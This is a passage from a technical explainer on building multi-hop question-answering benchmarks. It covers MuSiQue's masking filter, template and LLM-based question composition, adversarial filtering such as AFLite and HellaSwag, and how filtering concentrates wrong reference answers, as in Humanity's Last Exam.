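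Finally, a model can connect two passages for a bad reason. Suppose the passages include the one on Ghana, and a model always picks the country whose year of independence also appears in another passage. With all the passages, it answers India, because 1947 occurs twice. Without the Cold War passage, it finds no match and guesses. If it guesses wrong, it passes the probe for connecting evidence, although it never checked what else happened in 1947.

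## Can questions be composed so that each step depends on the one before?

The DiRe probe measures how far a model can get without connecting its evidence, but it doesn't change the questions. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), who also devised the probe, tried to build a collection in which such disconnected reasoning fails. They joined existing single-hop questions into longer ones and used trained models to discard links that a model could skip. The collection has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs.

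### Why extra hops can reward a shortcut

If a model gets each step of a question right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all k steps right with probability p^k, which shrinks as k grows. If the model can also answer the last step correctly without the results of the earlier ones, its probability r of doing so does not depend on k.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.9. If it carries out every step, it succeeds on 81% of two-hop questions, 73% of three-hop questions and 66% (0.9^4) of four-hop questions. If jumping straight to the last step succeeds with probability r = 0.7, that rate is the same for any number of hops. The shortcut is therefore the better strategy on four-hop questions, and training a model to get answers right would favor it. To prevent this, a benchmark builder has to push r below p^k for questions with k hops, which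 means below 0.66 for four hops.

Two of the models that Trivedi and colleagues tested gave results consistent with this. One splits a question into steps and answers them in turn. It scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. If every step had the same chance of success, the two-hop score would imply a chance of about 0.76 per step and predict scores of about 44 and 34 on the longer questions. The other model reads the question and all the paragraphs at once, and it scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. A model that often skips to the last step would be expected to score this way, but longer questions also contain more clues, which could also keep the score from falling.

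### The MuSiQue condition

One HotpotQA question asks which satirical novel made the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. It is meant to take two steps, first identifying the writer (Kurt Vonnegut) and then finding the satirical novel he is best known for. But the paragraphs provided with the question mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer the second step even with Vonnegut's name blanked out, and the first step is unnecessary.

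Trivedi and colleagues' filter would reject this question. They contrast it with one that asks only which novel the author was best known for, where the paragraphs mention three people known for a novel. To answer that version, the reader has to know which author is meant. Fixing the question requires both a vaguer last step, as Jiang and Bansal advised, and paragraphs that mention other candidates.

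To state the requirement generally, Trivedi and colleagues draw a question as a graph. Each step is a single-hop question qᵢ with answer aᵢ, and an arrow runs from qⱼ to qᵢ if qᵢ mentions the answer to qⱼ. Let M be a strong trained model and C the paragraphs. The question meets the MuSiQue condition if both of these hold:

- For every arrow qⱼ → qᵢ, M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked; C) ≠ aᵢ. The model has all the paragraphs but not the bridge entity, and it fails to answer the step.
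- For every step qᵢ, M(qᵢ; no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ. The model has the whole step but nothing to read, and it fails again.

The Vonnegut question breaks the first rule. The second rule is there to exclude steps that a model can answer from memory.

Both rules depend on the model M, so a question can meet the condition for one model and fail it for a better one. One published MuSiQue question first asks what McDonaldization is named after, which most people could work out from the word itself.

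### From single-hop questions to chains

Trivedi and colleagues started from five collections of single-hop questions about Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Each question came with a paragraph and an answer. Errors accumulate when questions are joined. If 5% of the single-hop questions were wrong, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain at least one wrong step. They therefore removed every question that none of five trained models could answer even partly, assuming that most of these were mistakes. They also removed questions whose paragraph had more than 300 words or fewer than 20, because they found the questions with short paragraphs too easy.

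Some steps in the pool are shorthand from a database, such as "Green" followed by "performer", rather than real questions. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) counts 2,304 of these among the 6,404 steps in MuSiQue's development set.

A program then looked for pairs of questions in which the second mentions the answer to the first. That answer had to be a named entity, the answer to the second question could not appear in the first question, and the two questions had to come from different paragraphs. Because two questions can use the same name for different things, the program also checked in three ways that both mentions referred to the same entity, for instance by searching Wikipedia for each mention and comparing the top results. Crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs for joining different entities.

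The filter applies the condition to each pair, but not strictly. For the first question, two copies of Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs, had to answer without a paragraph. The question stayed if their answers averaged less than 0.5 F1. For the second question, the bridge entity was masked, and two Longformers received the gold paragraph and nine distractors. The question stayed if their answers averaged at most 0.25 F1, or at most 0.75 if they had not identified the evidence perfectly. A masked question could therefore stay even if one of the two models answered it exactly right. Trivedi and colleagues did not test the second question without paragraphs, because the masking test already removes some of the questions such a test would catch.

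The filter kept 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the second. Most questions that mention an entity can apparently be answered without it, at least when the right paragraph is one of ten. Discarding these questions wasted little money, because they already existed and nobody had yet paid workers to join them. A builder who pays workers to write whole multi-hop questions would lose about three quarters of the budget to the same filter.

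The surviving pairs are links that a program can combine into longer questions. There are six shapes:

| Hops | How the steps connect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A chain | Who succeeded Namibia's first president? |
| 3 | A chain | What is the currency of the part of the UK where Billy Giles died? |
| 3 | Two separate steps feed the last | When did the first restaurant of the chain behind the word "McDonaldization" open in Horndean's country? |
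| 4 | A chain | When did Napoleon occupy the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died? (The question describes Marie Antoinette instead of naming her.) |
| 4 | Two steps feed a third, which feeds the last | How many Germans live in the former Portuguese colony on Aruba's continent? (The question describes Portugal as the country of a man called Prazeres.) |
| 4 | A chain of two and a separate step feed the last | When did the people who captured Malakoff come to the region around Philipsburg? |

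To keep the collection varied, the program used each bridge entity in at most 25 questions and each single-hop question in at most 100. Of the resulting questions, 68% are two-hop, 24% are three-hop and 8% are four-hop.

If a training question and a test question end with the same step, a model can answer the test question from memory. Trivedi and colleagues therefore split the questions so that the training set shares no single-hop question, answer to a step or gold paragraph with the development or test set.

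Each question then got its 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, the program searched with the text of all the question's steps, leaving out the answers that connect them. It searched only the gold paragraphs of the single-hop questions in the pool, not all of Wikipedia.

Crowd workers joined only at this point. Trivedi and colleagues chose 17 of the 100 who tried out. A worker saw the steps with their paragraphs, confirmed that each link joined the same entity, and wrote one natural question that used all the steps. Workers earned 25 cents for a two-hop question, 40 for three hops and 60 for four, about $11,000 in total. The researchers split the work into nine batches and read 10 to 20 questions by each worker after every batch.

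Trivedi and colleagues gave each question an unanswerable version, with the same wording but different paragraphs. The program picks one step at random and makes sure that the answer to that step appears in none of the 20 paragraphs. Their earlier sufficiency test, which deletes the gold paragraph, is less strict because another paragraph may repeat the fact. The collection with both versions is called MuSiQue-Full. One of the researchers judged 50 of its items by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

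### How well it worked

Trivedi and colleagues ran the same restricted models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue, and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions a program generated from templates. They trained each model separately on about 20,000 questions from each benchmark. One model picks a single paragraph and answers from it, much like the single-paragraph BERT of Min and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores for answers.

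| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| One-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected reasoning (DiRe score) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Shortcuts that work on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA work about half as well on MuSiQue. People outscore the best shortcut by 40 points on MuSiQue, 20 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 16 on HotpotQA, so MuSiQue leaves much more room for a model that connects its evidence to stand out.

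But the models of 2021 mostly didn't use that room. The model behind the DiRe scores got an ordinary F1 of 47.3 on MuSiQue, and its DiRe score of 37.8 is 80% of that. The share is also 80% on 2WikiMultihopQA (63.4 out of 79.5). MuSiQue made cheating less successful, but it lowered the model's ordinary score by about the same proportion.

The condition also doesn't hold for every question in the finished collection. When Trivedi and colleagues trained the filter's models on the final training set and applied the filter to the development questions, 79.0% of the second questions and 87.7% of the first ones passed, compared with 26.5% and 74.5% originally.

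The filter also cannot catch a fact that another paragraph repeats. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* reports on a system that searches for paragraphs one step at a time and uses a language model to judge whether they answer each step. In 15.0% of the steps where the search missed the gold paragraph, the judge still found the fact elsewhere. In 18.3% of the steps where the search found the gold paragraph, the judge decided that the step could not be answered. Some of these judgements may be wrong, but mismatches of both kinds make any test that deletes gold paragraphs less exact. Tao and colleagues found that, with current models, deleting the evidence for one step undid a correct answer only 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue and 16.6% on HotpotQA.

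The twins make the test much harder. As in the earlier sufficiency test, a model that misjudges either twin gets no points for the pair. The one-paragraph model's F1 on the test set falls from 35.7 to 2.3, and the question-only model's falls from 4.6 to 0. The best model that reads everything falls from 52.3 to 34.8. For the restricted models, much of the drop comes from the scoring. A question-only model sees the same words for both twins, so it has to misjudge one of them.

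### Which steps did the work

To find out which safeguards matter, Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt the collection with one safeguard removed at a time. The table shows answer F1 scores, with the finished collection in the first row. The last column gives the scores of a Longformer that reads the question and all the paragraphs.

| | One-paragraph model | Paragraphs only | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
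| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the masking filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With an ordinary random split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| With distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |

Without the filter, the one-paragraph model scores 59.2, almost as much as the model that reads everything. These questions have the same structure as MuSiQue's but are about as easy to answer through shortcuts as 2WikiMultihopQA's, so composition alone does not prevent them. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the unfiltered questions had no human wordings, so a language model wrote them, and its style may have made them easier or harder.

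Splitting the questions at random makes shortcuts even more effective. A model that never sees the question gets 69.5, and the one-paragraph model gets 85.1, higher than people score on the real collection. This is probably because the questions reuse answers and paragraphs. MuSiQue's 24,814 questions have only 4,132 different answers, and their steps draw on only 7,676 gold paragraphs. With a random split, most of the paragraphs in the test set would also be in the training set, and a model could learn which phrase in each is usually the answer. Lewis and colleagues found the same overlap in popular benchmarks, but composition makes it far worse because a single-hop question can appear in up to 100 longer ones. Composing questions and then splitting them at random may therefore produce a benchmark that is easier to cheat on than one written by hand.

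The choice of distractors matters because a model can learn what a gold paragraph looks like. MuSiQue's gold paragraphs all come from collections of paragraphs that people had already written questions about, so they probably contain more names and dates than a typical Wikipedia paragraph. When the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, a model that wasn't shown the question identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4. Its F1 fell to 0 when the distractors were gold paragraphs for other questions, because style no longer distinguished gold paragraphs from distractors.

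The number of distractors has a less clear effect. When the number of paragraphs went from 10 to 20, with distractors from the gold pool, the full-input model's score fell from 54.1 to 42.3, but the one-paragraph model's score rose from 28.0 to 32.0. In this case, more paragraphs made the questions harder without making the shortcut less useful.

### Composing from templates

2WikiMultihopQA is also a composed collection, but its builders relied on rules written by hand. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), a program takes facts from Wikidata and puts them into templates. The text of the Wikipedia articles serves as the evidence. There are four types of question:

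- Comparison questions set two things side by side, such as which of two people was born first.
- Inference questions use one of 28 logical rules. Joan of Valois's father was Charles of Valois, and his father was Philip III of France. Since a father's father is a paternal grandfather, the program can ask for Joan's paternal grandfather.
- Compositional questions join two facts that no such rule covers, for example the birthplace of a film's director.
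- Bridge-comparison questions do both, such as which of two films has the older director, and need four hops.

The program found distractors by tf-idf and kept those of the right type, so a question about a film comes with distractors about other films. The builders also split the data with a single-hop model, much as Yang and colleagues did for HotpotQA. That model scored 86.7 F1, which suggests that most of the template questions were easy to answer in one hop. On the finished benchmark, a single-hop BERT scored 55.9 F1, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA, so the templates brought only a modest improvement. The database also introduced errors, as it did not match the article in 8 of 100 questions checked by hand.

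Templates give every question an exact reasoning path, but they also create regular patterns that a model can learn. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, found that 2WikiMultihopQA's evidence is often in the first sentence of a paragraph, especially for comparison questions, which make up 46% of the benchmark. They added one unrelated sentence to each paragraph. This left the evidence intact, but the exact match score of a model trained only to give answers fell by 13.4%. On a small subset of HotpotQA, it fell by 3.0%.

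Comparison questions may also explain how a model that isn't shown the question scores 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The model identifies the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. The answer to a comparison question is often the subject of one of these paragraphs, so choosing one of their subjects at random will often give the right answer.

### Composing across text, tables and images

Questions can also be composed across different kinds of source. *MultiModalQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) contains 29,918 questions about text, tables and images, and 35.7% of them are meant to need more than one kind of source. Each question starts from a Wikipedia table. The entities in the table's cells link it to pictures, such as film posters, and to questions about text from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions. Crowd workers wrote the questions about images, and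 a program generated the ones about tables.

The program then combined these parts with three operations. Compose replaces an entity in one question with a second question whose answer is that entity, so "Where was Barack Obama born?" becomes a question about the birthplace of the 44th president. Intersect asks for the answers that two questions have in common. Compare asks which of two answers in the table has, for example, the earlier date. These operations yield 16 templates, some of which involve only one source.

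One question asks which film with the actor Ben Piazza came first, the one with Sylvester Stallone's son or the one whose poster shows half of a woman's face. The text identifies the film with Stallone's son as *Rocky V*, and the posters identify the other as *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*. The table gives their release years, 1990 and 1970.

The program's wording is stilted, so workers rewrote the questions at an average cost of 33 cents each. They earned a bonus if a baseline model answered their first version but failed on a revised one. The bonus encourages workers to avoid obvious clues, but it may also encourage obscure wording. Talmor and colleagues did not use a masking filter like MuSiQue's, so they did not check whether one part of a question still needed the entity that another part supplied.

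Their results for questions that need several kinds of source are in the table, as F1 scores on the test set.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs, table or images, without the question | 8.5 |
| Question only | 19.5 |
| One source, chosen to fit the question | 38.2 |
| Two steps across sources | 51.7 |
| People | 90.1 |

The third row is a fairer single-source test than HybridQA's. A classifier predicts which kind of source will contain the answer, and a model built for that kind reads only that kind. Together they score almost three quarters as high as the two-step model. Some of that score probably comes from guessing on comparison questions, which Talmor and colleagues also suggest as the reason for the question-only model's 19.5.

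They read 50 of the composed questions and judged that 46 needed several hops. Of the other four, three had weak distractors, such as a question asking for a year when only one year appears, and one had a clue that made the rest of the question redundant. But the sample is small, and HotpotQA's builders had been too lenient in their own hand check.

The two-step model scored 63.9 F1 when its first step was right and 37.4 when it was wrong. Talmor and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the first step. But the 37.4 is also evidence against this, because a model that needed the first answer should rarely answer correctly after getting that step wrong. Questions with an easy first step may also have an easy second one, which would widen the gap even if the second step did not depend on the first.

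### Language models as composers

Language models can now replace MuSiQue's crowd workers and much of its program. *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from one Wikipedia document and has a model choose a bridge entity, search for a second document about it and write two linked questions. The model then merges them into one question without naming the bridge entity. If a check finds a shortcut or a faulty link, the system tries another document. The check relies mainly on a language model reading the question and judging it, so it can miss a shortcut that a model would find by trying to answer. MuSiQue's filter has models try to answer the question with the bridge missing.

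*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a stricter way to make practice questions for models that search. A program follows Wikipedia links from the hidden answer to a widely known page. It then writes the question in the opposite direction, starting from the known page and describing each entity only by its relation to the previous one. A question stays only if a strong model without documents fails all eight attempts and a model with a search tool succeeds at least once in eight, but not too often. These tests show that a model has to search and that an answer exists, but not that every step is necessary, since a search may lead straight to the last page.

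A question's difficulty is a poor measure of whether its steps depend on one another. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier system that rewarded a question-writing model for questions that another model found hard. The question-writing model had produced more than 80% of its supposedly multi-hop questions without searching for a second passage, and most of the answers were already in the passage it started from.

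Their own reward compares the probability of the right answer with all the evidence to its probability under each of several shortcuts. These are no passages at all, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search, and each gold passage by itself. If ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, the gain is

g = ℓ(all the evidence) − the highest ℓ under any shortcut.

A question gets a content reward only if g is positive. Suppose the answer is one token long, and a model gives it a probability of 0.9 with all the passages and 0.6 with the best single one. Then g = ln(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. If the best single passage also gives 0.9, g is 0 and the question gets no content reward, even if it looks hard.

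Dr. Free makes MuSiQue's yes-or-no condition graded and applies it to whole questions instead of links. But for a three-hop question, it tests each passage alone and never two together, so a question that a model can answer from the last two passages, without the first, can still earn the full reward. MuSiQue's masking test covers this gap.

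## What does filtering questions against a model remove, and what does it let in?

MuSiQue's filter dropped steps that a model could answer while part of the input was hidden. Many benchmark builders instead drop whatever a model can answer with the full input. Some run a program that removes the predictable items from a finished collection. Others have crowd workers write questions while a model tries to answer them, and keep only the questions it gets wrong. Both methods make the benchmark harder, but a model can also fail a question because the reference answer is wrong.

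### Removing what a simple classifier can predict

The best-known filtering program is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works:

1. Train a language model on a random tenth of the collection and set that tenth aside. Run the model on every other item and store the numbers in its last internal layer. These are the item's features, and they stay fixed from here on.
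2. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple classifier on the features of the training part, usually one that only weights and adds them, and have it predict the labels of the held-out part. Do this for many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a set number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
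5. Return to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold, or when the collection has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Suppose an item lands in the held-out part 20 times and the classifiers get it right 18 times. Its score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 the filter removes it. None of those classifiers trained on the item, so a high score means that its label can be predicted from patterns in the other items, which the builder doesn't need to identify.

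Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The task was to tell which concentric ring a point belonged to, which a linear classifier can't do. They then added features that revealed the label for three quarters of the points, and the linear classifier could use these. After filtering, the linear classifier failed again while a more flexible one still succeeded, so the filter had removed the shortcut and left the task intact.

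The two are harder to tell apart with real data. The table shows accuracy on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, before and after filtering with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT.

| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of the drop in accuracy, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. The hypothesis-only score fell by more than 23 points, so the filter removed many of the pairs with clues in the hypothesis. But human scores also fell by ten points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are easy for good reasons. The gain from reading the premise also shrank, from 20.6 points to 14.1. One would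 expect this from a filter model that sees both sentences, because it removes pairs it solved properly as well as pairs it solved by a clue.

Filtering did help in training. A model trained on 182,000 more mildly filtered sentence pairs beat one trained on all 550,000 on HANS, a test made of sentence pairs in which matching words mislead. Its accuracy was 46% rather than 28% on one of HANS's three kinds of pair, and 39% rather than 22% on another. On most other tests the two models were about equal.

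### SWAG and HellaSwag

SWAG, a benchmark from 2018, gives the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible next sentences. One is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. A program trained classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones, replaced the machine-written endings they identified with new ones, and repeated this until the classifiers stopped improving. On the resulting questions, people scored 88% and the best models scored below 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%.

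In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why BERT did well on SWAG. Given only the endings, without the start of the scene, BERT still scored 74.8%, against 25% for guessing. With the words inside each ending also shuffled, it scored 60.4%. It had mostly learned to recognise the style of the language model that wrote the false endings. The small classifiers in SWAG's filter could not detect that style.

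Using BERT as the filter didn't repair SWAG. The old language model's wrong endings were so distinctive that BERT still picked the real one about 75% of the time, however often the program replaced the wrong ones. When GPT, a newer language model from OpenAI, wrote the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance. Zellers and colleagues therefore built HellaSwag using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from the how-to website WikiHow. BERT scored 47.3% on HellaSwag and people scored 95.6%.

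On the video captions, people at first chose the reference ending only 60% of the time, because the filter had favoured machine-written endings that were plausible. BERT scored 25.5% on the same material. Zellers and colleagues had workers rate the endings, replaced the false ones that seemed realistic, and kept the 25,000 scenes on which workers agreed most. People then scored 94% and BERT about 52%, so much of the difficulty the filter had created came from bad items.

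HellaSwag later had the same problem as SWAG. In 2025, a model trained only on its endings scored 87%, although some of that score may come from sensible inference. A filter only removes patterns that its own model can detect, and a stronger model may detect others.

### Writing questions that a live model gets wrong

A filtering program can only choose among existing questions, while a person who sees the model's answer can think of new ones. For DROP, a 2019 benchmark that requires counting, comparing or arithmetic over a paragraph, workers had to write questions that BiDAF, a reading model that predates BERT, answered incorrectly.

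*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) varies the strength of the model. A worker reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and highlights the answer, and the model then answers the same question. If the model's answer has an F1 overlap of more than 40% with the worker's, the model wins and the worker has to try again. The threshold keeps a worker from winning just because the model said "New York City" instead of "New York". The researchers ran this procedure three times, against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, and collected 12,000 questions each time.

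| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's exact match on SQuAD | 65.5 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| Workers' success rate against it | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that at least one of three other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| One person's F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Exact match of the same model, retrained | 11.6 | 18.9 | 16.1 |

Writing questions against a model made them more varied. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD's questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions written against a model also used more paraphrase, background knowledge and multi-hop reasoning, and background knowledge and multi-hop reasoning became more common as the model got stronger. The method therefore produces more multi-hop questions, but it doesn't check that any particular question has two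 hops.

Each collection also reflects the weaknesses of the model it was written against. Eleven percent of the questions written against BiDAF were comparisons, versus 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was bad at comparing. Some failures came from chance in training rather than the model's design. A new copy of the same model, trained on the same data with only the random starting point and the order of examples changed, answered between 12% and 19% of the questions that the old one had got entirely wrong (last row of the table). Bartolo and colleagues suggest writing questions against several models at once.

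The questions also become easier for newer models. RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD and all three new collections, had an exact-match score of nearly 60 on the questions written against BiDAF, compared with 62.6 for people.

The third row shows that for between 12% and 17% of the questions, none of three other people gave the expected answer. Bartolo and colleagues removed all of these questions from the development and test sets, which keeps most of the broken ones out of the scores but probably also removes some that were valid and just difficult.

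### Different without being better

A benchmark that keeps only the questions one model got wrong is unfair to that model. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out that another model can beat it without being better, by making different mistakes. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and 40 of their 100 errors are the same. If a builder keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although they were equally accurate on the original 1,000. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by training a new model on text that the filter model had never seen, so that it makes different mistakes.

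In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with each of 18 models on four test sets, two of sentence pairs and two of multiple-choice questions, and then evaluated all 18 on the remaining examples. Stronger filter models produced sets that were harder for all the models. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter model. Nearly every model dropped several places on sets filtered with that same model, and none rose.

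Some of this instability is harmless. On MNLI, a collection like SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. When 18 models score within ten points of each other, a few lucky answers can change their order. The filter model also does not always come last. BERT filtered HellaSwag and still had the best score on it, presumably because it was well ahead of the other models to begin with. Phang and colleagues recommend never judging the difficulty of a filtered set by the score of the model that filtered it. They think that using several different filter models might reduce the bias, though this would take far more resources.

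Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering reduces coverage. It removes questions that test skills the filter model has mastered, even skills essential to the task, and leaves the odd cases. A later model could then lose one of those skills with little change in its score. With hybrid questions, a full-input filter using a strong model would tend to remove ordinary questions, such as one that requires finding the 2012 flag bearer in the table and his date of birth in the biography, and keep those with strange wording.

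Despite this drawback, filtering lets builders compare strong models with a smaller test set. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand questions are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A benchmark that keeps the questions models can already answer therefore needs a huge test set to tell the best models apart. Bowman and Dahl would still prefer larger, better-checked benchmarks that keep ordinary questions.

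### Training on the questions that survive

Researchers also sometimes train models on filtered questions, hoping that a model that can't rely on shortcuts will read more carefully. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA (a similar model), or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay, and the first two earned 15 cents extra for each question that fooled the model.

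Models trained on the questions from the first two groups usually did better on other questions written against models, including those of Bartolo and colleagues. RoBERTa's exact match score, for instance, rose by 6 to 9 points. But the trained models usually did worse on twelve other question-answering benchmarks, including HotpotQA.

The researchers also built two training sets, one from the questions that had fooled BERT and one from a random sample of the same workers' questions, whether or not they had fooled it. On questions from Natural Questions, RoBERTa scored 51.0 exact match after training on ordinary questions, 50.6 after training on the random sample, and 41.4 after training on the questions that had fooled BERT. So most of the loss came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT, and little came from workers trying to fool it. BERT and ELECTRA followed the same pattern.

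Mixing the successful questions with ordinary ones remedies the problem in training. When Kaushik and colleagues added the successful questions to 23,100 ordinary ones, RoBERTa scored 72.6 on Natural Questions, against 73.0 when they added more ordinary questions instead. This remedy isn't available for a test set made only of successful questions.

### How filtering concentrates wrong answers

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate questions and 5% of them have a wrong reference answer. The filter model "fails" 95% of these 50, because it gives the true answer, or some other answer, and the reference disagrees. It also fails 20% of the 950 sound questions. The filter keeps

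- 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 questions with a wrong reference answer, and
- 0.20 × 950 = 190 sound ones.

Of the 237.5 questions that remain, 47.5 are wrong, which is 20%. The filter has quadrupled the error rate without adding any errors. An ideal model's expected score on this benchmark is at most about 80%.

The result depends mostly on how many sound questions the model fails. The table keeps the other two assumptions the same.

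| Sound questions the filter model fails | Wrong answers among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% |

Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong leaves a larger share of flawed questions as the model improves. If the model can answer almost all the candidate questions, most of the ones it appears to fail contain a mistake by the builder, such as an incorrect reference answer.

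The calculation assumes that difficulty doesn't affect whether the model fails a question, wrong or sound, but real errors probably cluster in the difficult questions. That would raise the error rate even without a filter. Phang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in SNLI and MNLI, where five people had labelled each test item. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, and agreement on the items it kept fell as the filter model got stronger. They could not tell whether the kept items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

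Checking the answers by hand works best after the filter, because reviewers then read 238 questions instead of 1,000 and still see 47 or 48 of the 50 errors. If they catch four out of five of those errors, the error rate returns to its original level of about 5%.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) is one project that takes precautions of this kind. Experts submit difficult questions with an answer such as a number or a polynomial, and five current models try them. The project accepts a question if at most three of the five get it right, so it can keep questions that some models solve, which corresponds to a higher row in the table. The guidelines also exclude questions that models fail for a trivial reason, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number. Accepted questions go through three stages of checks, and those that no model solved get an additional review.

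### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the most prominent benchmark built with a strict full-input filter. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. It has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, at graduate level or beyond. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. They also offered prizes, which the wiki page *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* on systems-analysis.ru lists as $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

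The first scores were therefore low by design. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.1%, and OpenAI's o1 got 8%. These scores are a poor measure of how much the models knew, because the questions they could answer had already been removed.

Several groups have since checked the reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the benchmark, cites a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* also sets aside a group of disputed questions for others to resolve, and measures how much the flaws distort models' scores.

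*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) later checked 99 text-only physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and have a single exact answer. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. With a sample this small, the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%.

Under the assumptions of the calculation above (the model fails 95% of wrong questions and 20% of sound ones), a candidate pool with 4% wrong answers would produce a benchmark with about 17%, and a pool with 8% would produce about 29%. Experts writing at the edge of their field could easily make that many mistakes. But the audits don't show the error rate before filtering, so the filter's contribution is an inference. Questions this difficult are also hard to review, which would leave many errors even in an unfiltered collection.

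The errors matter more now than when the benchmark came out and the best score was 8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If the error rates in the other subjects were like those in physics, chemistry and biology, a model that was always right would score between 70% and 84%, and Fable would already be close to the limit. Mathematics may have fewer errors, so the limit could be higher. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert check of six physics benchmarks. The experts found flaws in the materials or grading of every one and concluded that the benchmarks substantially understate what current models can do. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in each benchmark at least once in four tries.

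Humanity's Last Exam also has an official refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That score can't be compared with Fable's 74.2%, because both the model and the questions are different.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used a much looser filter for a benchmark with the opposite aim. They wanted questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They then wrote four variants of each question by changing names, order or layout, and at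 least one of seven models had to get each variant wrong at least once.

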